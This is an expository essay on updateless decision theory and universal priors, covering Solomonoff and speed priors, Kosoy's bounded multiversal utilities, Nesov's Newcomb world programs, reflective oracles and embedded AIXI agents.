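In an earlier paper, *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber imagined a Great Programmer who runs all computable universes on one Big Computer. The Great Programmer lists every possible program, shorter ones first. The computer spends every second step on the first program, every second remaining step on the next, and so on, so that it eventually gets to every step of every program. A very short program can organise all this. Computing just one universe usually takes far more information, because most individual histories have no short description. Schmidhuber finds the complete collection simpler than a single universe, and therefore more attractive.

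So far this doesn't favour simple universes, since each program runs exactly once. Weighting programs by their share of computing time wouldn't base the weights on length either. Schmidhuber's programs use three symbols (0, 1 and a comma), so the programs that are three symbols long take places 14 to 40 on the list. The program in place 14 gets one step in 16,384, while the equally long program in place 40 gets about one in a trillion.

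The weights come from a separate assumption. Schmidhuber asks how likely it is that our universe runs on a short algorithm, and says that answering this requires a prior over algorithms, with the universal prior as "the obvious candidate". This prior weights a program by the chance of guessing it at random, symbol by symbol, so a given three-symbol program gets 1/27 wherever it is on the list. Our history so far has been regular when it could have been much noisier, and Schmidhuber uses the prior to infer that the algorithm behind it is probably short. That inference is sensible for somebody who already accepts the prior, but it can't also be the reason for accepting it.

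If the random symbols went straight onto the output tape instead of into the program, an agent using the resulting weights could never learn anything. Every history of n bits would have the same weight, 2^−n, whether or not it had a pattern. After a million 1s in a row, half of the remaining weight would still be on histories that continue with a 0. This is still a valid way to share weight equally among infinitely many worlds. The earlier argument doesn't rule it out, because there are too many infinite histories to put in a list. Each one has a weight of zero, as each point does in a uniform distribution on an interval.

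Lang randomises the program because the future seems to follow from the past by precise rules. He therefore assumes that something computes our world, and since we don't know which program it is, he treats all infinite strings of code, rather than all histories, as equally likely. Short programs then get more weight because more strings begin with them. This is probably the most natural argument for 2^−L. But someone who doubts that worlds are the outputs of a machine has no reason to accept it, and even someone who agrees might want to consider more than length.

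In the 2000 paper, Schmidhuber argues that the most plausible prior may be his speed prior, which also penalises universes that take a long time to compute. A prior based on description length alone gives a short program the same weight even if it runs forever. The speed prior's basic postulate is that everything the fastest general method cannot compute within time t has a total prior probability of 1/t. It implies that the universe has a probability of at most 2^−n of lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far. It also implies that apparently random events such as beta decay must follow a hidden pattern that is quick to compute.

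### Kosoy's glider maximiser

Vanessa Kosoy (2015), in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, combines length-based weights with UDT. Her possible worlds are infinite sequences of bits. She takes these as a stand-in for Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures, which nobody knows how to define properly. The weights come from the Solomonoff measure μ, the universal prior for endless histories. If U(x) is the utility of the sequence x, the quantity that matters is

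$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \int U(x)\,d\mu(x)$$

As in UDT generally, nothing the agent sees changes μ. The agent compares policies by using its uncertain beliefs about mathematics to estimate what this integral would be if it followed each one.

Kosoy requires U to be bounded, because otherwise the integral may not converge. If U is unbounded, an n-bit program can produce a history whose utility grows faster with n than any computable function, while the program's weight falls only as 2^−n. Adding a few bits could then always raise the utility by a larger factor than it lowers the weight.

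Her example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern of cells that travels across the grid, and the agent wants as many gliders as possible in the region it can influence. For each moment t, its utility function counts the gliders in that region and multiplies the number by β^t, where β is a constant between 0 and 1. Then it adds up the results. The region grows with time, but β^t shrinks faster, so the sum is bounded.

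This agent takes it for granted that the world is a Game of Life. Kosoy wants one that looks for gliders in any world, so she chooses an encoding e that matches every possible history of the grid with exactly one sequence of bits. The histories don't have to obey the rules. To evaluate a sequence, the new utility function

- decodes the sequence into a history of the grid;
- finds the cells where the rules of the game hold, and counts the gliders there;
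- subtracts a penalty for the cells where the rules fail, and discounts later moments as before.

Most sequences decode into noise and get little weight. But suppose somebody in our universe is running the Game of Life on a laptop. If, for illustration, a 1,000-bit program outputs a description of our universe and another 200 bits are enough to extract the game's cells from it, together they form a program of about 1,200 bits that outputs the game's history. This program contributes about 2^−1200 to that history's weight. So the agent cares slightly about what happens in the game, even without being given a definition of a laptop.

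Kosoy thinks human values may have a similar form, with people and their feelings in place of gliders. An agent with such values would care about anything that a short program can decode into people, whether those people are biological or emulated on a computer.

Kosoy argues that changing the encoding can change a history's weight only by a limited factor. Suppose a program outputs a history in the encoding e, and a translator of K bits converts e into another encoding, e′. Attaching the translator to the program gives a program for the same history in e′ that is K bits longer. The history's weight under e′ is therefore at least about 2^−K times its weight under e. A translator in the opposite direction gives the corresponding upper limit, so the weight changes by a factor of at most about 2^K either way. If 0 means an empty cell in one encoding and a full cell in the other, the translator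 only has to flip bits, so K is small.

A commenter called 2^K "a pretty large factor". With K = 10, one history's weight can rise by a factor of about 1,000 while another's falls by the same factor, so the ratio between them can change by a factor of about a million. He added that a factor of 2^K is harmless in prediction because it causes at most about K errors, but no evidence can correct a utility function in the same way. He also described how to rig an encoding so that the agent takes some silly action whenever it receives a certain input. Kosoy accepted that the prior over histories depends on the encoding, but said that an encoding rigged this way would be about as complex as a universal machine rigged to produce the same action. On her account, the choice of encoding is as arbitrary as the choice of machine but adds no new kind of arbitrariness.

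### No privileged machine

Dai had given up on objective measures years earlier, partly because they depend on a choice of machine. In a message of September 2007, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he argued that there are infinitely many universal machines, and so infinitely many universal priors. To make one prior the objective measure, we would have to justify its machine as uniquely suited to the purpose, and "we don't even know what that justification might look like". In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), he asked what it means that nobody can define complexity without a free parameter. One possible answer is that complexity is subjective. A commenter suggested that every language has its own bias. Turing machines give short descriptions of discrete, grid-like worlds, English gives short descriptions of worlds full of minds, and some other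 language would favour continuous mathematics.

Schmidhuber calls the choice of machine unimportant because of the invariance theorem, but the constant in that theorem can be very large. Different priors converge with more data, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence is in tension with using computable approximations, the usual answer to the prior's uncomputability. Matolcsi thinks the choice of machine is a problem for every formal prior he can think of.

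When Dai asked Kosoy this question, she answered that one can treat only the product of utility and measure as meaningful. Changing the machine is then equivalent to changing the utility function. She told another commenter that an agent's choice of Solomonoff measure is as arbitrary as its choice of what to value.

A change in the weights can be offset by a change in the utilities, but Kosoy's requirement that utility be bounded limits which changes are possible. Without it, one could trade any set of positive weights for any other. The weights from two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, so the utilities that offset the difference are still bounded. Switching to weights that fall much faster than 2^−K would require utilities that grow without limit in complex worlds, which Kosoy doesn't allow. Together, the bounded utility function and the measure therefore rule out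 caring a lot about complicated worlds in general.

An agent could still care very little about simple worlds. If U lies between 0 and 1, its product with the measure can be anything from zero up to the measure itself. Dai had already suggested this to her. He thought it plausible that complexity doesn't tell him how much to care about a world, and "is just a limit on how much I can care", since he is a being of finite complexity himself. He knew of no strong argument for caring exactly in proportion to the Solomonoff measure, an idea that appealed to him mainly because there was no good alternative. The ceiling on computable weights supports his view, because it limits only how much an agent with a describable pattern of concern can care about complicated worlds.

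Kosoy partly accepted the comparison. She agreed that if any bounded utility function is allowed, the measure only determines how the product behaves in the limit. But she thought that if utility functions have to be computable, places with short definitions would always get some extra weight. To cancel that weight, a utility function would have to be lower wherever the Kolmogorov complexity K is lower, and no algorithm can compute K.

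### Worlds that no program computes

A measure on the outputs of programs also seems to leave out most of mathematics. Dai wrote in 2007 that he hadn't realised how small a part of mathematics computation was until he read Hartley Rogers's textbook on recursive functions. He argued that if we can't rule out uncomputable structures, our decisions should take them into account, so they need a weight above zero. He tried a measure based on the length of a structure's description in set theory. That covers more, but one still has to choose a set theory, and it omits, for example, a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true. Replacing the universal machine with one that has access to an oracle (a device that answers some uncomputable question) would also leave out some structures, whichever oracle one chose.

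Dai also uses Berry's paradox to argue against every candidate for a universal prior. For any distribution P, let x be the first object in some standard order whose probability under P is below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a number far too large to write out. That definition is a short description of x, so a truly universal prior ought to give x a much higher probability than P does. A commenter objected that the definition can't be used to compute x, so it isn't a description in Solomonoff's sense. Dai asked in reply how we can be so sure that physics isn't uncomputable in a way that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us.

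Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had answered an earlier version in the thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He said the universal prior is meant to do at least as well as any computable distribution over the universe, which doesn't require the universe itself to be computable. He added that if somebody's reasoning about uncomputable things is itself a computation, the prior already includes it.

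This is a good answer for prediction, but it doesn't help much with the weights in UDT. The Solomonoff measure gives uncomputable histories some weight as a group, because a short program that copies its coin flips to the output almost always produces one. But each uncomputable history has zero weight on its own. Worlds with a real halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop, have zero weight even when taken together. A UDT agent with this measure would not care what happened in those worlds, even if it lived in one.

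In her first reply to Dai, Kosoy considered an alien artefact that seems to be a halting oracle. Whenever we can prove from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, whether a program halts, the artefact agrees with the proof. She said the simplest hypothesis would be that it reports what ZFC can prove. Dai asked what she would think if it also gave sensible answers where ZFC proves nothing, and she said she would then suppose it used a stronger theory. He pointed out that any formal theory leaves some programs undecided, whereas this artefact always answers, so enough tests could rule out every simple theory.

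At that point she withdrew the argument and offered a theorem that every testable sequence is computable. A sequence x is testable if some program can read any infinite sequence y and output probabilities that approach 1 if y is x and 0 if it isn't. She didn't give the proof in the thread, but it is short. From some step N onwards, the probabilities for x stay above 1/2, while those for any other sequence eventually drop below it. A program that knows N can go through longer and longer beginnings of sequences and discard each one whose probability is 1/2 or less at step N or later. Eventually all the remaining beginnings agree on the first bit, then on the second, and so on, and those are the bits of x.

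No test can distinguish a halting oracle's complete list of answers from all the alternatives, even in the limit. Someone who wants only to make predictions might reasonably drop such hypotheses. But tests help someone find out which world they are in, and Dai had held since 2001 that people can care about worlds they will never observe. Kosoy also thinks only computable objects exist at the fundamental level. If that were true, it would settle the question, but Dai saw no way to be so certain of it, given how many mathematicians believe they study something real.

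In *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, Treutlein (2018) argues that uncomputable universes should get some credence above zero because more may be at stake in them. He models universes as sets of "value locations". A computable universe has at most countably many of these, while an uncomputable one may have uncountably many. The wager has much less force in Kosoy's framework because her utility functions are bounded, so even uncountably many value locations can't raise a world's utility above the bound. An agent with unbounded utility can't dismiss the wager so easily, but it also needs another way to make its sums converge.

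### Weight on programs or on outputs

Kosoy's measure gives weights to outputs, whereas the sum for EU(f) weights each individual world program. This difference often doesn't matter. If utility depends only on the output, counting the two programs for x in the earlier table separately gives the same total as giving x their combined weight. Counting only the shorter program, however, would be a mistake.

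Lang gives an example with three probabilistic laws, in which the third tosses a fair coin and then follows the first or the second. Giving each law a weight of 1/3 leads to the same predictions as giving the first two 1/2 each and the third nothing, because the third law's weight divides equally between the other two. The choice between these priors doesn't matter to a predictor or to an agent that values only the outputs, but it can matter to an agent that cares which law is operating.

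Weighting programs can also make the choice of machine matter more. If each law gets the combined weight of all the code that specifies it, the weights from two universal machines can differ by more than any constant factor, as Lang shows in an argument he credits to Cole Wyeth. For instance, one machine might require every law's code to be written twice, which would turn a weight of 2^−10 into 2^−20 and a weight of 2^−100 into 2^−200. Weights of 2^−K(P_i) avoid this because they depend only on the program's text, and the invariance theorem holds for texts.

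Dai asked Kosoy why an agent should care only about the bits a machine outputs and not about the computations inside it. A machine may have to simulate a very long history before it prints a single bit, and what happens to the people in that history never appears in the output. These computations count in Dai's own 2009 theory, because utility there depends on a program's whole execution history. Two programs with the same output can therefore have different utilities, and one may call the agent's algorithm while the other never does.

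## What it means for a world to contain the agent's algorithm

A world program can depend on what S returns without calling S, so searching its text for calls is a poor way to tell whether it contains the agent. A program can contain S in at least four ways, most of them hard to see in the text.

Newcomb's problem has room for all four. A player faces an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box with either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the closed box (option 1) or both boxes (option 2). Earlier, a reliable predictor put the million in the closed box if it predicted option 1, and left the box empty if it predicted option 2. A world program for this problem might

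- call S by name, once to settle what goes in the closed box and once to settle what the player takes;
- run a differently written program that always returns the same output as S, like S′ in Dai's post;
- simulate physics until a brain or a computer that carries out S takes shape, though S appears nowhere in the source text;
- include a predictor that reasons about S without running it, perhaps by searching for a proof that S returns 1.

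If our universe is a program, it presumably contains us by simulating physics, since the laws of physics include no terms for particular people. In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of a world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

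A predictor that accepts only valid proofs can't conclude that S returns 1 unless S does return 1, so its prediction depends on S even though it never runs S. A fallible predictor depends on S only to some degree, but in Newcomb's problem a very small degree is enough to make option 1 better. If the prediction is right with probability p whichever option S returns, option 1 is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and option 2 is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Option 1 is worth more when p exceeds 0.5005.

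### Nesov's Newcomb programs

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) uses Newcomb's problem to show how easily one can overlook a dependence. B(n) is the contents of the closed box after prediction n, so B(1) = 1,000,000 and B(2) = 0. E(n) is what the player gets from the open box by choosing n, so E(1) = 0 and E(2) = 1,000. All of Nesov's programs return B(prediction) + E(choice), but they differ in where they get the prediction and the choice.

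| Program | Source of the prediction | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| world() | agent() | agent() |
| world2() | agent2() | agent() |
| world3(action) | agent2() | the parameter "action" |
| world3′() | agent2() | agent(), passed to world3 |

Here agent() is the agent's algorithm, and agent2() is a program that always gives the same output but may otherwise differ from it.

Suppose the agent inspects world2() and looks for its own name or its own code. It finds only the choice, and treats the prediction as fixed. If the prediction is 1, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If the prediction is 2, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Taking both is $1,000 better either way, so the agent returns 2. But then agent2() also returns 2, the closed box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that noticed that both the choice and the prediction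 depend on its output would compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and take only the closed box.

The program world3(action) makes this mistake even more tempting because it has a parameter that explicitly represents the agent's action. The agent's output does go there, but the payoff depends just as much on the prediction, and the parameter doesn't show that dependence. Nesov calls the tendency to favour the dependence shown by the parameter "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to plug agent() into the parameter, which gives world3′(), a program with no parameters. Once the code of world3 is written out inside it, world3′() is the same as world2(). The agent then has to work out every dependence from the definitions of the world and of itself.

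One commenter assumed that a world program should contain at least one call to agent(). Nesov replied that he could have replaced that call too, with a third equivalent program, agent3(). The world program would then not mention agent() at all, but its output would still depend entirely on what the agent returns.

Nesov argues that an agent can control a program without parameters, even though the program's code already determines its output. The agent doesn't know that output, and it can settle the truth of certain statements, such as "agent() returns 1", by deciding. Suppose it proves that if agent() returns 1 then world2() returns 1,000,000, and that if agent() returns 2 then world2() returns 1,000. Nesov calls this a "moral argument" for option 1, because the agent is programmed to act on such a proof. One of these two implications has a false premise, so it would hold whatever its conclusion.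 The agent can't prove which one that is, so both look like ordinary predictions.

The method would fail if the agent could prove in advance that it won't return 2, because it could then prove that returning 2 would make world2() return any number. Nesov mentions a safeguard in the comments, which is to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. As long as its reasoning is consistent, it can then never prove that one of its actions is impossible. In Dai's theory, the mathematical intuition finds these dependences. Nesov credits Vladimir Slepnev, who also wrote the original world(), with a concrete algorithm that finds them by proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

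### Could we keep the agent out?

Some LessWrong participants wanted world programs that don't contain the agent. In their design, the decision theory reads the text of the world program and produces a strategy. The world program then takes this strategy as an argument and consults it whenever somebody makes or predicts a decision. It may not refer to the agent's choices in any other way. In Newcomb's problem, the world program would consult the strategy for both the prediction and the choice, so the agent would see that both depend on the strategy.

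This arrangement separates the question, the answer and the method of finding the answer. It also excludes problems that seem pointless, such as a world that pays a dollar if the source code of your decision theory is a prime number.

Opponents asked how anyone could check that a world program obeys the rule. Someone could rename every symbol in the agent's code, scramble it, run it in an emulator inside another emulator, and insert the result into a world program along with a planet and a few billion people. The program's text would contain no visible reference to the agent, but events on the planet might depend on the agent's decision. Banning certain names or patterns wouldn't catch this copy. A perfect test for equivalence would, but no algorithm provides one.

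A defender of the rule replied that the world is like a challenge and the strategy like a response. The strategy doesn't exist yet when someone writes the world program, so the program can't contain it. But the program can contain a copy of the agent's code, which already exists and will produce a strategy when it runs. If someone changes the world program, the agent may choose a different strategy, and so may the copy.

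The rule seems a sensible convention for people who invent puzzles, because they know where they put the dependences. Nobody can impose it on the actual universe, where human minds run on the same physics as everything they try to influence. Including the prime-number world also does no harm. Its utility is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can notice this and ignore it.

In a harder variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates a standard UDT agent, whoever the player is. A UDT player effectively faces the ordinary problem, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. A player with a different algorithm can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The UDT player can't copy this, because if its algorithm chose both boxes, the simulation would too. But a programmer who knows this problem is coming would do better to build a different agent. One suggested lesson is that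 an agent shouldn't identify itself by source code alone and should also consider who built it and why. Critics answered that for any algorithm, someone can design a problem on which it does badly, so losing on one such problem proves little.

### Worlds that drop out

If nothing in a world depends on what S returns, the world adds the same amount to EU(f) for every policy, so it cancels out when policies are compared, however large its weight. Such a world does not affect the choice of any entry in the policy, whereas the excluded urns were irrelevant to only one entry.

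For example, suppose a lifeless universe has a weight of 0.9 and two inhabited worlds have weights of 0.06 and 0.04. Policy f gains one unit of utility in the first inhabited world, and policy g gains one unit in the second. The difference is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so f is better. If we delete the lifeless universe and scale up the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the difference becomes 0.2 and f is still better. Only the ratios between the weights of dependent worlds affect the choice. The lifeless worlds that troubled Dai when he asked what the weights mean therefore don't affect the decision itself, even if their programs are very short.

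A world that runs S and throws away the result also drops out, while one that never mentions S may stay in.

An agent will often be unsure whether a world depends on its choice. Suppose the mathematical intuition assigns a 1% chance that one unit of utility in a world of weight 0.9 depends on that choice. This contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the comparison, more than the 0.005 from one unit in a world of weight 0.005 where the dependence is certain. So a heavily weighted world has no effect on the comparison only if the agent is sure that its choice makes no difference there.

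The cancellation also requires separable preferences. It fails for the agent who wanted at least one library to survive. If a library survives in world A whatever the agent does, the agent gains nothing by saving the one in world B, but if the library in A is certain to burn, the agent's goal depends entirely on saving the one in B. What happens in A therefore changes the decision, even though A is independent of S in both cases.

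### An agent that can't be in its own worlds

No algorithm computes K, so in general no program can compute EU(f) exactly with the weights 2^−K. An ideal agent that did so would not be a program. No computable world program could run it, so the agent would be choosing between policies for worlds that didn't contain it. A program could agree with the ideal agent on any finite set of inputs, because a finite table of answers is always computable, but not on all inputs.

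Researchers have mostly studied this problem through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI weights computable environments by description length, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter mention that AIXI is often compared to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses.

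A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth positive weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) why agents that reason about each other have trouble getting such a prior. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow. If player 1's best policy isn't on player 2's list, we can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs, and perhaps player 2's best policy, which may now be missing from player 1's list. Adding that policy can change player 1's best policy again. The players need lists that already include the best policies of players who use those lists.

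### Settling for an approximation

The most direct response is to let S be an ordinary program that only approximates the ideal, so that a computable world can contain it. One such proposal starts with a prior on all programs and searches for a limited time for proofs that a given action secures at least a certain expected utility. It then takes the action with the best guarantee. This agent doesn't need to find itself in the world's text, because any program that it can prove equivalent to itself counts as a copy. But the time limit means that it can miss dependences with long proofs, and it is no longer guaranteed to weigh every world correctly, as the ideal agent is.

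Wyeth and Hutter examine a different compromise, called joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions, as if one program had produced everything. The agent remains uncomputable, so its history still comes from outside the set of hypotheses. They test the worst case with an environment that copies each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never properly learns this rule, and the total probability it assigns to the correct responses tends to zero. AIXI's usual predictor, which treats actions as outside inputs, keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

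However, if we rescale the universal prior's predictions for the next symbol so that they sum to 1 at each step, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that never stops producing responses, whatever the actions are. Nobody knows whether something similar holds for random environments. The failure may also be less serious than it looks, because the harmful action sequences are uncomputable and joint AIXI might never choose one.

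### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Another response is to enlarge the set of worlds until it includes the ideal agent. A halting oracle, the device from Dai's exchange with Kosoy, isn't enough, because a machine with the oracle can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict other machines that use the same oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano construct an oracle for that purpose in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A machine M may toss coins and consult the oracle. Given M and a number p, the oracle must answer yes if the probability that M returns 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

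The oracle's random answers prevent paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always returns 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always returns 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies all these conditions at once. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses such oracles to define a wider set of hypotheses, which includes every distribution that a coin-tossing machine can compute with the oracle's help.

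An agent can now be an ordinary part of a world program. In one example from *Reflective Oracles*, the world pays $20 if the agent returns 0 and $15 if it returns 1. The construction uses a machine E that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If we measure utility as dollars divided by 20, then u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75, and E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The oracle answers no, which counts as 0, so the agent returns 0 and gets the $20. The same method works if the world contains other agents who are consulting the oracle about this one, and nobody gets stuck in an endless loop of simulations.

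However, the construction assumes that somebody has supplied a function W_A(a), which gives the world's outcome if the agent takes action a. W_A only has to match the real world W for the action the agent actually takes. Nesov's world3(action) satisfies this condition, and so does a function that returns $1,000,000 for option 1 and $1,000 for option 2. The two functions differ on the option the agent doesn't take, and the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on that difference.

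Fallenstein and colleagues choose the causal version, in which the agent's output changes and everything else stays fixed. Their agents therefore always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect even against exact copies of themselves. So reflective oracles allow a world to contain an ideal reasoner, but the reasoner needs something more to determine which parts of the world depend on it.

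In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant credit the framework with treating agents like any other part of the environment, but say it still has several major limitations. Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about a version of AIXI that uses such an oracle. One reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so a computer can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values, though it can't indicate when they have. This gives the agent an algorithm that someone could stop at any time for a provisional answer, which is a better result than anyone has demonstrated for AIXI itself. But the model still assumes unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation.

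### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues take the self-reference further by giving an agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's observations and its actions. Such an agent is uncertain about its own policy and has to predict it like anything else.

They design a new oracle for these agents, which answers questions about a universal predictor instead of about individual machines. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all machines that can consult the oracle, subject to a restriction on how often they do so. The weights can be 2^−K, where K is the complexity of the machine's text. That text is finite even if the machine's behaviour is uncomputable, since it contains instructions to consult the oracle and not the oracle's answers. Weighting by description length therefore still makes sense for worlds that contain an ideal agent. (How many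 bits the agent's own code adds is another matter.)

The main theorems show that the predictor exists and that the set of universes, unlike the two players' lists, is closed. Combining these agents with an environment that a machine of the same kind can run produces another universe in the set. Each agent's prior then contains a grain of truth, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

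Meulemans and colleagues prove this for both the new oracle and reflective oracles. If a machine might run forever without answering, a reflective oracle arbitrarily divides the missing probability between the answers 0 and 1, which affects the mixture. The new oracle leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's prior does. But it requires all agents to share one prior, and it allows only a limited number of questions per action, so the agents have to approximate their plans. With a reflective oracle, agents can have different priors and plan over an infinite future.

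An earlier agent called Self-AIXI weights a universe by multiplying a weight for the agent's policy by a weight for the environment, which treats the two as independent. Another theorem is that the universal prior never factors in this way, whichever universal machine defines it. The joint weight of a policy and an environment can exceed the product of their separate weights by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses pairs built around the same complicated subroutine, which a joint description needs to include only once.

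When one of these agents considers an action, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. Two copies that recognise their similarity can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues present this as a way to get the benefits of controlling every instance of one's algorithm without having to specify what would happen if a fixed algorithm returned a different output. Nesov's agent looks for a proof that connects its output to the world's output, whereas these agents rely on a correlation in their beliefs.

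A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good decisions. The same paper proves that an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge to the best response to its own beliefs, for some computable environment and some choice of universal machine. An agent may be convinced that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, and so never collect the evidence that would correct this belief. The agents are also uncomputable, and they must all consult the same oracle, whose answers are consistent with one another from the start. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the good behaviour would survive.

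These agents also update their weights on everything they observe, which a UDT agent doesn't do. The construction provides a set of world programs, weighted by 2^−K, that can contain ideal reasoners, and a UDT agent could in principle use the same set. But the convergence theorems are about beliefs that change with the evidence. They don't show that an agent that keeps its original weights and chooses a whole policy would belong to one of its own worlds.

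## When a complete definition outweighs an incomplete one

Whether a definition of a world can gain weight when it is completed with the agent's algorithm, S, depends on what one takes the incomplete definition to be. If it is a world program that merely calls S, and S takes 300 bits, writing in the code for S lowers the program's weight by a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

The program with the bare call is a template, which can't run until something fills the gap. A template together with its filling is a completion. Suppose the template takes 1,000 bits and the machine reads the filling, written in self-delimiting code, straight after it. If the filling is a 300-bit S, the completion has 1,300 bits and a weight of 2^−1300. A five-bit program that always returns 0 could also fill the gap, and that completion would have a weight of 2^−1005.

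If the template means "a world of this kind, whatever makes the decisions in it", then it stands for the whole set of its completions, and its weight is their sum:

$$\sum_q 2^{-(1000+|q|)} = 2^{-1000}\sum_q 2^{-|q|}$$

Here q runs over all the fillings, and |q| is the length of q. By the Kraft inequality, the sum on the right is at most 1, so the template weighs at most 2^−1000. It weighs at least 2^−1300, because the completion with S contributes one of the terms. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any of its terms, so a template in this sense always weighs at least as much as any of its completions, regardless of the machine or the rule for setting the weights.

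The template's weight is the sum of the weights of the worlds that fit it. Replacing that sum with 2^−K(T), where K(T) is the complexity of the template's own text, can give the opposite result, because 2^−K(T) is the weight of a string with a mark in it. For example, a text of a million zeros has a very short description. If we cut 300 zeros from a random place and mark the gap, a description of what is left has to include the gap's position, which takes about 20 bits. The template is then about a million times lighter under 2^−K(T) than the original text, which is one of its completions.

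### Hypotheses and descriptions

Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote the first of the Newcomb programs that Nesov discussed, made a related point on LessWrong about religion and other large claims. He argued that a hypothesis is a set of possible worlds, and its probability is the total weight of those worlds. A claim with a long statement is therefore not necessarily improbable, though people often argue as if a statement of m bits had a prior probability of 2^−m. For example, "A and B and C and D" takes about as long to write as "A or B or C or D", but it can never be more probable, because any world where all four are true is also a world where at least one is.

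A hypothesis can take arbitrarily many bits to state and still be nearly certain. For example, suppose a program is so complicated that it has almost no weight. The hypothesis that our world is any program except that one is nearly certain, but stating it takes about as many bits as the excluded program does.

Slepnev also gave an example of a short statement with a tiny probability. The statement is that the correct theory of everything is the first algorithm, in alphabetical order, whose Kolmogorov complexity is 3^^^^3, a number even larger than the 3^^^3 in Dai's argument. Any program that produces this algorithm must be at least 3^^^^3 bits long, so the weight is practically zero. The statement only provides a condition for accepting a program if somebody presents it. No short procedure can find the program, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. A commenter noted that if the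 statement used "length" instead of "complexity", a short program could produce the algorithm, and the weight would be fairly large.

If a program can check a criterion, the criterion can be turned into a generator. Another commenter suggested going through all the candidate worlds in a fixed order, testing each one, and outputting the Nth that passes. The resulting program has to contain both the test and the number N. For example, suppose the candidates are all the strings of 20 bits. The test "the first ten bits are zeros" passes 1,024 of them, so N takes 10 bits. The test "all the bits are zeros" passes only one, so N isn't needed. If a test passes every string, N takes 20 bits, the same as writing the string out.

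Suppose the 1,000-bit template asks for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. There are 2^1000 ways to make them, and the criterion "the answers are those that S gives" allows just one. A program can't use this criterion without S, even though it looks much more compact than a list of 1,000 answers. The criterion "the answers are those of the policy with the highest EU(f)" doesn't mention S, but with weights of 2^−K no program can find that policy in general. So a definition that describes its agent only by how well the agent does isn't yet a world program, and it can't be compared by weight with one that contains the agent's code.

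A fair comparison needs two programs that both run, so each must fill the places where the template needs a decision. The program that fills them with S can outweigh the other in several ways, depending on what the other uses instead.

### Storing the agent's choices

The crudest substitute for S is a list of the answers it would give. Each yes-or-no answer takes one bit, so the total lengths are as follows.

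| Number of choices | Template with S | Template with a list | Heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,300 bits | 1,200 bits | the list, by a factor of 2^100 |
| 300 | 1,300 bits | 1,300 bits | neither |
| 1,000 | 1,300 bits | 2,000 bits | S, by a factor of 2^700 |

The program with S uses 300 bits to define it, however many choices there are, while the list grows with every choice. The two programs are equally long at 300 choices if each takes one bit, or at 150 if each has four options and so takes two bits. With 1,000 one-bit choices, the complete definition has about 5 × 10^210 times the weight of a program that leaves S out and reproduces its behaviour from stored data. If the template doesn't fix the number of choices, the list also needs a header, which takes 21 bits for a 1,000-bit list in the self-delimiting code with the leading 1s.

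This result is more fragile than it looks from the numbers, partly because it requires the list to be hard to compress. If every answer from S is yes, then "yes, a thousand times" takes far fewer than 300 bits, and the program with S gets less weight.

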